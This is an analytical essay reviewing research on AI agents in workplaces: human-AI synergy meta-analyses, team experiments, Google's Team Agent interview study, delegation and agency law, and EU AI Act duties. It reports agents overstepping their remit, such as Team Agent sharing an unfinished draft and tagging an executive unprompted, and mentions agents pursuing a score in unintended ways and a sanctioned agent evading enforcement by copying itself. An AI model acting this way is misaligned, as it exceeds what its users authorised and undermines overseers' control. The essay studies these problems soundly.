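Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends that companies treat agents more like employees, which sounds like the opposite of BCG's advice. He means that agents should have defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluations, and that people should remain responsible for oversight. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. Kropp told Fortune that he was not advising companies against naming their agents or putting them on charts, as long as they managed the effects.

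The disagreement is therefore smaller than the articles' titles suggest. A company can write down what its invoice agent may do, test it every month and make the accountant its owner without calling it an employee. Shneiderman could accept all these measures for a supertool. The measures may well help, but the managers' experiment did not test whether naming a responsible owner leads people to find more errors.

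The experiment gives some support for his view that such labels can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, at least in companies that have made them official. But it gives no reason to think that an agent should do less on its own, because ALEX-3's drafts were finished before the managers saw them, and the experiment did not vary whether it could send emails or post entries. A company could remove Heath Ledger from its chart and still let it schedule payments overnight. To find out how much authority the agent should have, the company would need to vary the agent's permissions while keeping its title the same, and count the wrong payments.

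## How agents perform inside human teams

A company that counts its agent's wrong payments needs a baseline. If an accountant makes fewer mistakes with the agent than she did without it, the agent has helped her. The company may also want to know whether the pair does better than the agent would alone. In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two working alone.

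### Two yardsticks for output

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, in which a person with AI outperforms the same kind of person without it, from human-AI synergy. Synergy is harder to achieve because the combination must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Their meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before companies sold agents that operate computers.

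In one of the studies they discuss, people did several tasks with the same screen and equally accurate AI advice:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have gained another 4 by accepting every answer the AI gave. With the birds, people and AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people are better at judging when to overrule the AI if they are good at the task themselves.

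The averages fit this explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

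The kind of work mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative work came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of work was statistically significant.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is roughly what Hughes and Habli call an assistant. Only three experiments divided the job into parts beforehand and gave some to the AI. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about AI advice but offers little evidence about agents that do part of the work themselves.

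A lack of synergy is not enough reason to remove the person. The comparison slightly disadvantages teams because it uses the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores in each experiment, and chance is likely to have raised that score a little. It also covers only what the experimenters measured. If the agent matched invoices more accurately without the accountant, the company might stop asking her to review routine matches, but it would still need someone to be responsible for the payments.

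### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The version of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review:

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
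| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI models improved greatly between the two reviews, but the pattern stayed the same. This is understandable because a stronger AI gives people better advice but also raises the score that the human-AI combination has to beat.

Most researchers still don't test for synergy. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new review come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual of these experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The estimated gain over people working alone may also be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

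Two features that made no significant difference in 2024 now seem to matter. People and AI working together did better on both measures when they handled different parts of the job. When the AI explained itself, people gained more compared with working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat these results as ideas for future experiments. A division of labor would suit the accountant, who could leave routine matches to the agent and settle the disputed bills herself.

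The review is also an example of a long task given to agents. OpenAI's models searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and one of Anthropic's models rechecked samples of the work. That model found no wrong figures in 30 papers and agreed with 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A sample like this can catch a copying error fairly well but is much less likely to reveal that the agents missed an important study.

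The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the technology. For example, a large experiment at Procter & Gamble took place in the summer of 2024 but did not appear in a journal until June 2026.

### A "teammate" that answered prompts

The Procter & Gamble experiment is probably the best-known study of AI in teamwork. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 791 of the company's professionals, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. (The 2025 working paper of the same title reported 776.) The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

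Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. The AI also seemed to replace some of what a colleague from another department would contribute. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. When the researchers separated the stages of the work, AI mainly improved people's initial ideas. It helped less with choosing the best idea, so human judgment remained valuable for that choice.

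People who used AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it. But participants had joined a program to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been a little disappointed. The AI groups also had an hour of training in prompting and a list of recommended prompts.

Despite the paper's title, the system was a tool rather than a teammate by the definitions used in this dispute. It was built on GPT-4 and answered when somebody typed a prompt. It had no role of its own in the company and could not contact a colleague or change a shared file unasked. The experiment supports the claim that a person with a good tool can sometimes match two people, which Shneiderman could cite as easily as his opponents. It cannot show synergy because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

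### An agent in a shared workspace

For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, revised October 2026), Ju and Aral built an online workspace with a chat window beside an advertisement, and tested an AI agent that could act in it. Every ten seconds, the software prompted an AI model, GPT-4o, to choose whether to do something. The agent could send a message, edit the text, or choose or generate a picture. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad.

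In October 2024 Ju and Aral randomly paired each of 2,234 Americans with either a human or an AI agent. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could for a think tank's annual report, with a chance of winning $100. Nobody told them what kind of partner they had until afterwards. Of those with an agent, 94.5 per cent recognised that it was an AI, but only 57 per cent of those with a human partner recognised that they were working with a human. Ju and Aral counted undecided answers as guesses of AI, which explains some of the errors.

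| | With an agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Messages per person | 56% more |
| Edits people made to the text themselves | 73% fewer |
| Quality of the text, on a seven-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
| Quality of the picture, on the same scale | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the texts | Lower |

The 50 per cent gain is in output per person. One person with an agent made about three quarters as many ads as two people working together. An employer who pays by the hour may care more about output per person, but one who needs as many ads as possible by the end of the day would want a second person rather than an agent.

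It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the agent. In human pairs, both partners had to confirm an ad before submitting it, whereas the agent had no say in submissions. Human pairs may have been slower simply because they had to agree. People working alone would also have avoided that delay, but Ju and Aral had no such group and acknowledge that they cannot measure what the agent added. No agent worked alone either, so the experiment tests neither of Vaccaro and colleagues' yardsticks.

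Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times. Ads by people with agents did about as well as ads by human pairs, with no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or reading time. The researchers estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. Since 0.14 per cent of views led to a click, that amounts to one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views.

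The messages may reveal more than the sales figures about how people saw their partner. Human pairs apologised for delays, made small talk and discussed which color would work better. People with agents gave more instructions and made more suggestions. They also left about 58 per cent of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50 per cent in human pairs. Many people directed the agent much as they would a tool, although Ju and Aral present it as an active collaborator and it could take the initiative at any moment. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* likewise gave AI much more rigid instructions than they gave colleagues.

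Among people working with agents, those who kept their messages to the task made better ads, while human pairs whose conversation was friendlier made more ads. But participants weren't assigned a style of conversation, so tone may not explain these differences. For example, people with more experience of AI may both write clearer instructions and make better ads, in which case changing tone alone wouldn't help.

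Both experiments used models from 2024 and lasted a day or less. GPT-4o's poor judgment of pictures, in particular, is weak evidence about current models. The participants also had no colleagues to consider, so an agent's mistakes affected only one person, for at most 40 minutes.

### Team Agent at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, which Google researchers published in September 2026, examines an agent called Team Agent that more than 20 teams at one large technology company used over five months. The teams included researchers, product developers and technical support staff.

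Team Agent had its own account, so people could share a document with it as they would with a colleague. It read team chats, shared files and code. It could summarise discussions, schedule meetings, report software faults and send private messages. People could tag it to ask for help, but it could also do any of these things unprompted. It also had a coaching function and commented on how people talked to each other. Its developers gave it a friendly personality to encourage people to treat it as a teammate, and made it highly proactive, partly to see how people would react. It resembles products now on sale, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag and Slack's Slackbot.

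In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 Team Agent users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers. Four had used it for five months, but eight had used it for a month or less.

Some of the people who built the agent also co-wrote the paper. To limit their influence, the company brought in other researchers after the launch to choose the participants, conduct the interviews and analyse them. The developers saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotations. They also reviewed the finished paper and contributed technical details. The unflattering results suggest that this worked reasonably well, though everyone involved had the same employer.

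Interviews like these can show that a kind of problem occurs and how people understood it, and they are particularly good at finding problems nobody had thought to measure. They can't show how common a problem is, especially since the researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. They also can't show whether the teams got more done, because the researchers didn't measure output or include comparison teams. Staff at a technology company may also be unusually patient with experimental software, or unusually good at spotting its faults.

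### Permission to read, without knowing the rules

Many of Team Agent's mistakes involved files it was allowed to open. It treated all documents in a shared folder as equally current and quoted old or speculative notes as fact. One participant said it talked about them "like it's the law of the land". When two versions of a document differed, it reported a contradiction. One morning, developers found notifications about a batch of such comments, and checking them took time from their work. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or read.

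The agent also misjudged rank and timing. It tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports, although executives at that level don't fix bugs. In another team, a participant mentioned looking forward to showing colleagues a poster, and the agent immediately posted a link to the unfinished draft.

Ordinary permissions would not have prevented these mistakes. The poster was in the team's folder, where the agent was supposed to look. A human colleague would probably have realised that "I can't wait to show you" means "not yet". An invoice agent with access to the company's files could similarly send a supplier last year's discount terms or copy the finance director into every small dispute.

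Stricter rules can also make an agent less useful. To protect privacy, the developers prevented Team Agent from using anything it learned in a private conversation when it acted in a group chat. Some participants thought this removed much of its value. A good project manager often learns something in confidence and acts on it in a meeting without revealing it. One participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes could not tell what they should share, so the rule would be hard to write down for an agent.

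The agent's access also brought benefits. One participant had sent a design document to the team's chat, where it got lost for a month. When a technical lead asked Team Agent to suggest a good design document, it found that one, and the lead approved it. The agent was responding to a request in this case, and a good search tool might have given the same answer. But Team Agent also found a software fault unprompted, in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

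### When colleagues stop helping

The most worrying finding comes from one participant, who said that when people asked for help in the team chat, Team Agent sometimes reacted without actually helping. Colleagues then assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing. The participant called this a bystander effect, after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to somebody else.

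Team Agent acknowledged messages, as Klein and colleagues wanted automation to do. But in a human team, a thumbs-up under a request often means that the person has taken it on. The agent's thumbs-up carried no such commitment, and it may have left the person asking worse off than no response would have. An agent should probably either wait to acknowledge a request for help until it has something to offer, or say plainly that it can't solve the problem.

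One person's account can't show that this happens often. The company could find out fairly easily, because its records contain more than 41,000 turns of conversation. Researchers could also stop the agent from reacting to a random selection of help requests and compare how long people waited for a human answer with and without a reaction.

Other participants moved conversations about hiring into private chats without the agent, and one suspected that the whole team had begun to use its main chat less. The agent's presence felt like surveillance to several people, though the company's email and chat systems already stored the same messages.

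The two yardsticks miss effects like these because they compare one person working with AI to the person alone and the AI alone. An agent could make the accountant faster while her colleagues in purchasing spent their mornings answering its unnecessary questions. To detect this, a company would have to compare whole teams with and without the agent, and count the time everyone spent correcting it.

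### Who may start an action

The studies that Yan cites suggested that unprompted help works best when it is well timed. Team Agent's users disagreed about more than timing. The same kinds of behavior could please one person and annoy another:

| What Team Agent did unasked | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested moving a long discussion to a meeting | It ended a tedious exchange | It interrupted a useful debate |
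| Commented privately on someone's behavior | It asked a team leader not to criticise it in public, which impressed a colleague | It objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke |
| Joked, praised people and used emojis | It seemed to understand the team better | It seemed false or unprofessional |
| Searched project material for problems | It found an obscure software fault | It filled documents with false alarms |

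In some of these cases, the agent was right once and wrong the next time. Software can count the messages in a discussion, but it takes more understanding to tell whether people are stuck or having a good argument. People also have to deal with the consequences of the agent's mistaken suggestions. One participant observed that when the agent proposes a meeting between two people who don't want one, one of them has to turn the other down.

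People also disagreed about what authority an agent should have, even when it was right, so they would not agree on one setting for the whole team. Some refused to let a program give them feedback, which they considered a manager's job. One manager could imagine the agent being useful because it might criticise a boss when no employee dared to. Another participant wanted it to be less deferential and to challenge people as a good project manager would.

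The researchers emphasise that people's reactions also depended on whether they felt they had chosen the agent. One participant's team, whose vice president the agent had tagged 16 times, gave it a name and called it "she". That participant was patient with its faults because the team was trying something new. Another, who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", resented nearly everything it did.

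This explanation is plausible, but the causation could also be reversed, since people who come to dislike a system may remember its arrival as an imposition. Every team member had signed a consent form before the agent joined. The agent could send private messages only to people listed as having agreed to receive them, yet one participant did not remember anyone agreeing. Perhaps an administrator had filled in the list without explaining it. A signature is also weaker evidence of willing consent when the rest of the team wants the agent and refusing would delay everyone.

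It would help to treat initiative as a matter of degree. An agent can notice something, mention it to one person, announce it to the group or change a shared file, and each of these needs a different level of permission. Team Agent could have asked the poster's owner privately whether to share the link, which would have kept the benefit of what it noticed and avoided the embarrassment. Private messages annoyed some people too, but people can ignore an unwanted question, and sharing a draft can't be undone once a colleague has opened it.

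### Agency that is earned

Several participants said that an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One explained that a junior colleague starts with easy tasks and gets more power after doing them well. Team Agent had started with nearly all its abilities switched on. Another participant said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams put the agent on probation themselves by limiting it to low-risk work in an internal chat, where they could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them.

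These participants used "agency" to mean permission to act without a request. They wanted the agent to first show that it could follow instructions reliably. This idea suits both sides of the dispute. Supporters of AI teammates can compare it to how trust develops between colleagues, and Shneiderman's supporters can point out that people decide at every stage what the machine may do.

The comparison with a new employee has weaknesses, however. Managers can give a junior accountant more freedom after a good month partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can trace a difficult payment probably also knows not to bother the finance director repeatedly. Team Agent could be excellent at finding software faults and hopeless at judging a conversation, and one participant said that such extremes rarely occur in the same person. Good work on one task is therefore weak evidence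 that managers should give the agent more freedom on another.

An employee also usually remembers being corrected. One participant could tell Team Agent to respond less often, and it would agree, but the participant could not see whether or where its memory had changed. A probation period is of little use if nobody can tell what the agent has learned.

A team might also give its agent more freedom because people are tired of checking it, and wrongly describe the result as trust. One participant felt obliged to watch everything Team Agent did, which is hard to keep up for months. In Anthropic's test, testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands the longer they had been approving requests.

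A company could guard against this by deciding beforehand what evidence it requires and granting permission for one kind of action at a time. The accountant's agent might begin by drafting emails about missing invoices without sending them. She would record how many she sent unchanged, how many she corrected and how many she decided not to send. After perhaps two hundred drafts with very few serious corrections, the agent could send routine requests to regular suppliers on its own. It would still have to ask before writing about a disputed bill, because none of the drafts had involved one. She would also need to repeat the trial whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model, since the trial had tested only the old one.

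## Whether agents need a category of their own

Several researchers have concluded that "tool" and "teammate" are out of date, and some propose a third category. An agent that needs a probation period, and another whenever its vendor updates it, doesn't fit either word very well, because a calculator needs no probation and a human colleague doesn't have to repeat it after a software update. Since new terms are easy to coin, each proposal should be tested by what a designer or manager would do differently if it were true.

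### An actor with nothing at stake

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Google's study of Team Agent, makes the most direct case for a new category. It reports that Team Agent shared some of the control that a tool leaves to its user, since it started actions, judged discussions and assigned people work by tagging them. But the usual ways of keeping a teammate in line depend on a human who cares about reputation and can feel shame, so they don't work on software. The researchers therefore propose to treat such agents as "non-human organizational actors", which can do things inside an organization but have no experiences, no stake in their relationships and no tacit grasp of social rules.

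The last part of this definition may become outdated, because later models may read a conversation better than Team Agent did. The lack of a stake will probably last longer. It also affected how people treated the agent. One participant observed that colleagues would patiently explain things to a junior team member but expected an agent to be useful at once.

The proposal passes the practical test fairly well. Chat programs and document editors are built for users who can explain their changes, take the blame for them and undo them. When Team Agent set off a series of edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate or reverse them. Under the proposal, software would give agents their own kind of permissions, label their actions, and let people undo a whole series of them. If the accountant's agent wrongly merged two suppliers, she could reverse every match that followed from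 the mistake. Managers would write a code of conduct for the agent, keep some spaces for people only, and state who is responsible for what it does.

Shneiderman could accept nearly all of this for a supertool, since he already asks for audit trails and reversible actions. The new category adds more when several people share one agent. A participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people giving it orders. A tool usually has an obvious operator, but nobody had settled whose instructions this agent should put first. A designer who took the proposal seriously would need a rule for this. For example, the accountant might decide about invoices and her manager about spending, and the agent would report any conflict to both.

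### What managers do with an AI employee

Wiles and colleagues think managers already behave as if a third category existed. They describe AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates", as quoted in an editor's note introducing a repost of O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026).

That description rests mainly on the small group of managers whose companies list agents on their charts, and other answers from the same experiment fit it less well. At companies without such charts, about 85 per cent of managers who read that an AI tool had drafted their documents were willing to coach it. The figure was 8 points higher for a human employee but only 2 points higher for an AI employee, and the 2-point difference could be due to chance. Calling the AI an employee also had no significant effect on how much decision authority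 managers wanted to give AI. In these respects, they seem to have regarded ALEX-3 as a tool.

Wiles and colleagues offer a more useful idea, the accountability wedge, which is a gap between who seems responsible for a mistake and who can face consequences for it. A manager they interviewed said of the AI's errors that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology", but also said the company would not give the AI a poor review or withhold a bonus, which would leave nobody to answer for the errors.

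A manager who wanted to close the gap would name a human owner for each agent, set a minimum standard of review for high-stakes decisions, and make sure that asking a colleague for a second review did not replace her own. None of these steps depends on whether managers actually think of agents as a third category.

### Influence on the user

Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, objects to the word "tool" because it hides how an assistant can influence its user. A tool amplifies a person's input, but an assistant that watches users, talks to them and adapts to their reactions forms a feedback loop around them. Rosenberg calls such a system a prosthetic. He is thinking mainly of assistants in glasses or earbuds, and he warns that users won't know whether control lies with them, the agent or the company behind it.

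Tools can have feedback loops too, so a loop alone doesn't distinguish an assistant from a tool. With Shneiderman's phone camera, the photographer moves, sees the picture change and moves again. An assistant differs because a company may give it a goal that its user doesn't share. The word "prosthetic" doesn't express this difference clearly, because an artificial leg has no company setting goals for it.

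Rosenberg argues that an agent should not try to talk people into anything they have not explicitly asked it to help with. Even then, he would allow adaptive influence only in medicine, health and education, case by case and with the user's consent. He also wants agents to say when they are speaking for a sponsor, or lawmakers to ban advertising in conversation altogether.

These rules cover a risk that permissions miss. Suppose the accountant's agent can't make payments but recommends a financing service that pays the agent's maker a commission. She may approve the deal herself, and the log will record it as her decision. A designer who followed Rosenberg would at least make the agent disclose the commission. His essay is a forecast and reports no test of wearable assistants, though the experiments on flattery show that an AI's replies can change how people judge their own conduct.

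### A wider system around the agent

Shah and White (2024), in *Agents Are Not Enough*, are less concerned with what to call an agent than with what should surround it. They observe that an agent takes some agency away from its user to save her time and effort. It is worth having only if the benefit exceeds the cost, including the loss of privacy and the time she spends answering its questions. Better models alone won't ensure this, so they propose a system with three parts:

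- Agents are narrow modules, each trained for a specific task.
- Sims represent the user. Each Sim captures one side of her life and has its own privacy settings.
- An Assistant knows the user well, deals with her directly, and calls on Sims and agents when it needs them.

For the invoices, the accountant would talk only to her Assistant. A work Sim would hold her tolerances and her preferences about suppliers, but nothing about her family. One agent would match invoices, and another would write reminders. This plan would replace one agent that has access to everything with several that each have access only to what they need.

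The Sim is supposed to deal with agents so that the user does not have to keep intervening, but it would then make some of the decisions that give her control. If the Sim wrongly told the reminder agent that she didn't mind being blunt with a supplier, she might find out only from the supplier's reply. Shah and White present the system as a vision and do not test it. In *Here come agents*, Shah (2025) repeats that such a system must put users, their tasks and their contexts at the center, a principle both sides of the dispute could accept.

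### Delegation

The older model of delegation may make a third category unnecessary. In delegation, a principal instructs an agent to act on her behalf and answers for what it does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses economics and the common law to apply this model to AI. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Human principals and their agents have faced such questions for centuries.

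The model is most useful for deciding what to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists properties of a task that should affect how a person delegates it, including how easily she can verify the result and reverse its effects.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the cost of monitoring can make a person cheaper than an agent for high-stakes work. Suppose an agent drafts a response to a disputed bill in two minutes, but an accountant needs 50 minutes to check it. A human assistant needs an hour to write the draft, which the accountant can check in ten minutes. If the accountant's time costs twice as much as the assistant's, using the agent costs as much as 100 minutes of the assistant's time, while using the assistant costs as much as 80.

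Software can also enforce the terms of a delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that names a user, Alice, as the agent's owner and lets the agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, unless Alice cancels it early. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a delegation might also apply only in one region, require approval from several people, or limit how many times the agent can pass on its authority. The accountant's company could let its agent send reminders to European suppliers until the end of the month, and require both her and her manager to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Unlike Lemkin's instructions to the Replit agent, these limits would not depend on the agent following them.

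### Where delegation fails

The model works less well once something goes wrong, because its methods for controlling an agent were designed for people. Kolt divides them into incentives, monitoring and enforcement.

A company can pay a sales agent a commission, but an AI agent has no use for money. Developers might be able to make a program care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence rather than bad motives, and a bonus wouldn't help an agent understand an unfamiliar discount. By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were highly competent and pursued a score in a way that OpenAI had not intended. A bonus wouldn't have helped there either, though a clearer goal and stronger barriers might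 have.

Human specialists are already hard to monitor, because employers often hire them for knowledge the employers lack. AI agents are even harder to monitor because they work faster and on a larger scale. A company can use other AI systems as monitors, but Kolt warns that these are subject to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

The comparison with people is weakest on enforcement. The accountant's company can dismiss its agent by withdrawing its access, but it can't fine it or damage its career. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring some agents to have registered capital or insurance. The model is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner let a slave manage and that capped the owner's liability. Such a fund could compensate a supplier, but the loss would fall on whoever had paid into it, and if the cap were too low, the supplier would bear the rest.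 The paper also warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and return with new credentials, much as some companies close to escape their debts and reopen under another name.

Human agents also owe their principal loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that this duty spares the principal from spelling out everything the agent may and may not do. An employee who looks for a cheaper supplier knows without being told that she must not favor her brother's firm. A program has no such duty, so its user or developer has to specify more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that current models carry out any request that doesn't break a safety rule. They want agents to question requests that are technically permitted but ambiguous in context, or ask a person to verify them.

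Under agency law, whether an agent can commit its principal to a contract also depends partly on what the third party, here the supplier, knows about their relationship. If the accountant's agent accepts a new price by email, the supplier may reasonably believe that the company has agreed. A careful designer would have the email state what the agent can agree to and who must confirm the rest.

Delegation is therefore a useful model for limiting an agent's authority, but a poor one for punishing its mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority, which goes too far when the recipient is a program. The accountant can authorize her agent to send reminders, but she or her company still has to answer for them.

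### Whether a third category would blur responsibility

Supporters of human-centered AI can reply that a third category would repeat the problem with "teammate". An "organizational actor" sounds like something that acts on its own account, and a manager could blame it as easily as the company in Krass's article blamed Kevin. The findings of Wiles and colleagues support this reply. The researchers write that a position between tool and human worker weakens accountability, and they report worse checking among managers who seemed to put AI there. The Google researchers recommend creating a category much like the one Wiles and colleagues warn about.

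The Google researchers could answer that the danger comes from leaving the category undefined. They also think "teammate" makes accountability unclear, and they want a clear chain of responsibility for each agent. Calling Team Agent a tool would not have settled which of its nine bosses' instructions it should follow.

Both arguments are sound, and a company can act on both by giving agents a category of their own for technical purposes but not for assigning blame. In the company's software, an agent should have its own account, its own limits and a label on everything it does. If it used the accountant's login, the log would attribute to her changes she had never seen. But when the company records who must answer for a payment, it should list only people.

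### What companies call agents, and the controls they provide

Companies rarely use such careful language to describe their agents. Wiles and colleagues collected several examples. Microsoft has marketed autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", the bank BNY Mellon says it has "digital employees" on its payments team, and Amazon Connect describes "intelligent teammates" and says the next phase is not about AI as a tool. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent was "technically an equivalent peer", with a job description and performance targets.

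The controls are much more like those of a machine. Three systems that earlier sections discussed show the contrast:

| System | How its maker presents it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Team Agent (Google) | A "teammate" with a friendly personality | An administrator chooses the files it can open and the people it may message; users can write #NoAgent on anything it should not read, or remove it from a chat |
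| Operator (OpenAI, 2025) | An "active participant" rather than a passive tool | The user types passwords and payment details, and approves orders and emails |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | An agent for programmers | The user can reject a plan and interrupt the work; either the user or an automated check approves actions |

No developer relies on an agent to behave responsibly without controls. Even Team Agent, which its developers wanted people to treat as a teammate, has two controls that a human colleague would object to, an administrator and a tag that makes it ignore content.

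The kinds of control differ, however. Operator and Claude Code can stop before a particular action, which suits a single user who is waiting for the result. Team Agent's controls mostly limit what it can see and whom it can contact. They would not have stopped it from tagging a vice president in 16 bug reports, and people had no clean way to undo its edits. In this small comparison, the system that looks most like a colleague gives people the least control over individual actions.

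Some people may also see an agent's name but not its controls. Everyone in a chat sees the agent presented as a friendly teammate, but only the administrator sets the list of people it may message. Some users moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent instead of marking their messages #NoAgent. They may not have known about the tag or trusted it, or they may have found a separate chat easier than tagging every message.

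Controls become harder to use as the number of agents grows. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, Sverker Janson says he has seven agents running in parallel windows. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis complains that such windows don't show what each agent is doing or how their work fits together. A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell which agent to stop. Adomaitis suggests borrowing from strategy games, in which players see their units laid out spatially and can group, stop and start them with simple commands.

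Adomaitis also describes an experiment in which several agents spent two weeks building a large software product. They got stuck in loops when every step needed full validation, and succeeded only when they could leave some errors to fix later. That approach is reasonable for unreleased software but would be a bad way to pay suppliers, so a useful control panel would also have to distinguish tasks where corrections can wait from tasks where they can't.

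Products sold as teammates but controlled like tools resolve part of the dispute. The two sides never disagreed much about access, and these products suggest that companies largely agree with them. But the products leave open whether a friendly name makes people less likely to use the controls. A company could measure this by naming the agent in some teams but not others, and counting how often each team rejects a plan, stops the agent or undoes its work.

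### Whom the law holds responsible

Kolt notes that under American common law, an agent must be a person, or an organization or other entity that can have rights and obligations. An AI agent does not qualify, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around the system, though it is not always clear which. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Anat Lior's argument that an AI agent may have several principals, including its developer and the company that deploys it, and that they could be jointly liable. The same review points out that such proposals rely heavily on the common law and leave out other legal systems, including the civil law that most of Europe uses.

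The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Recording a person's name in a log would not meet that standard if the person had no power to stop the agent.

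Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act classifies systems largely by their use, so calling an agent a tool or a coworker does not change these duties. An agent that only reconciles invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that also monitored the accountant's behavior and evaluated her performance might.
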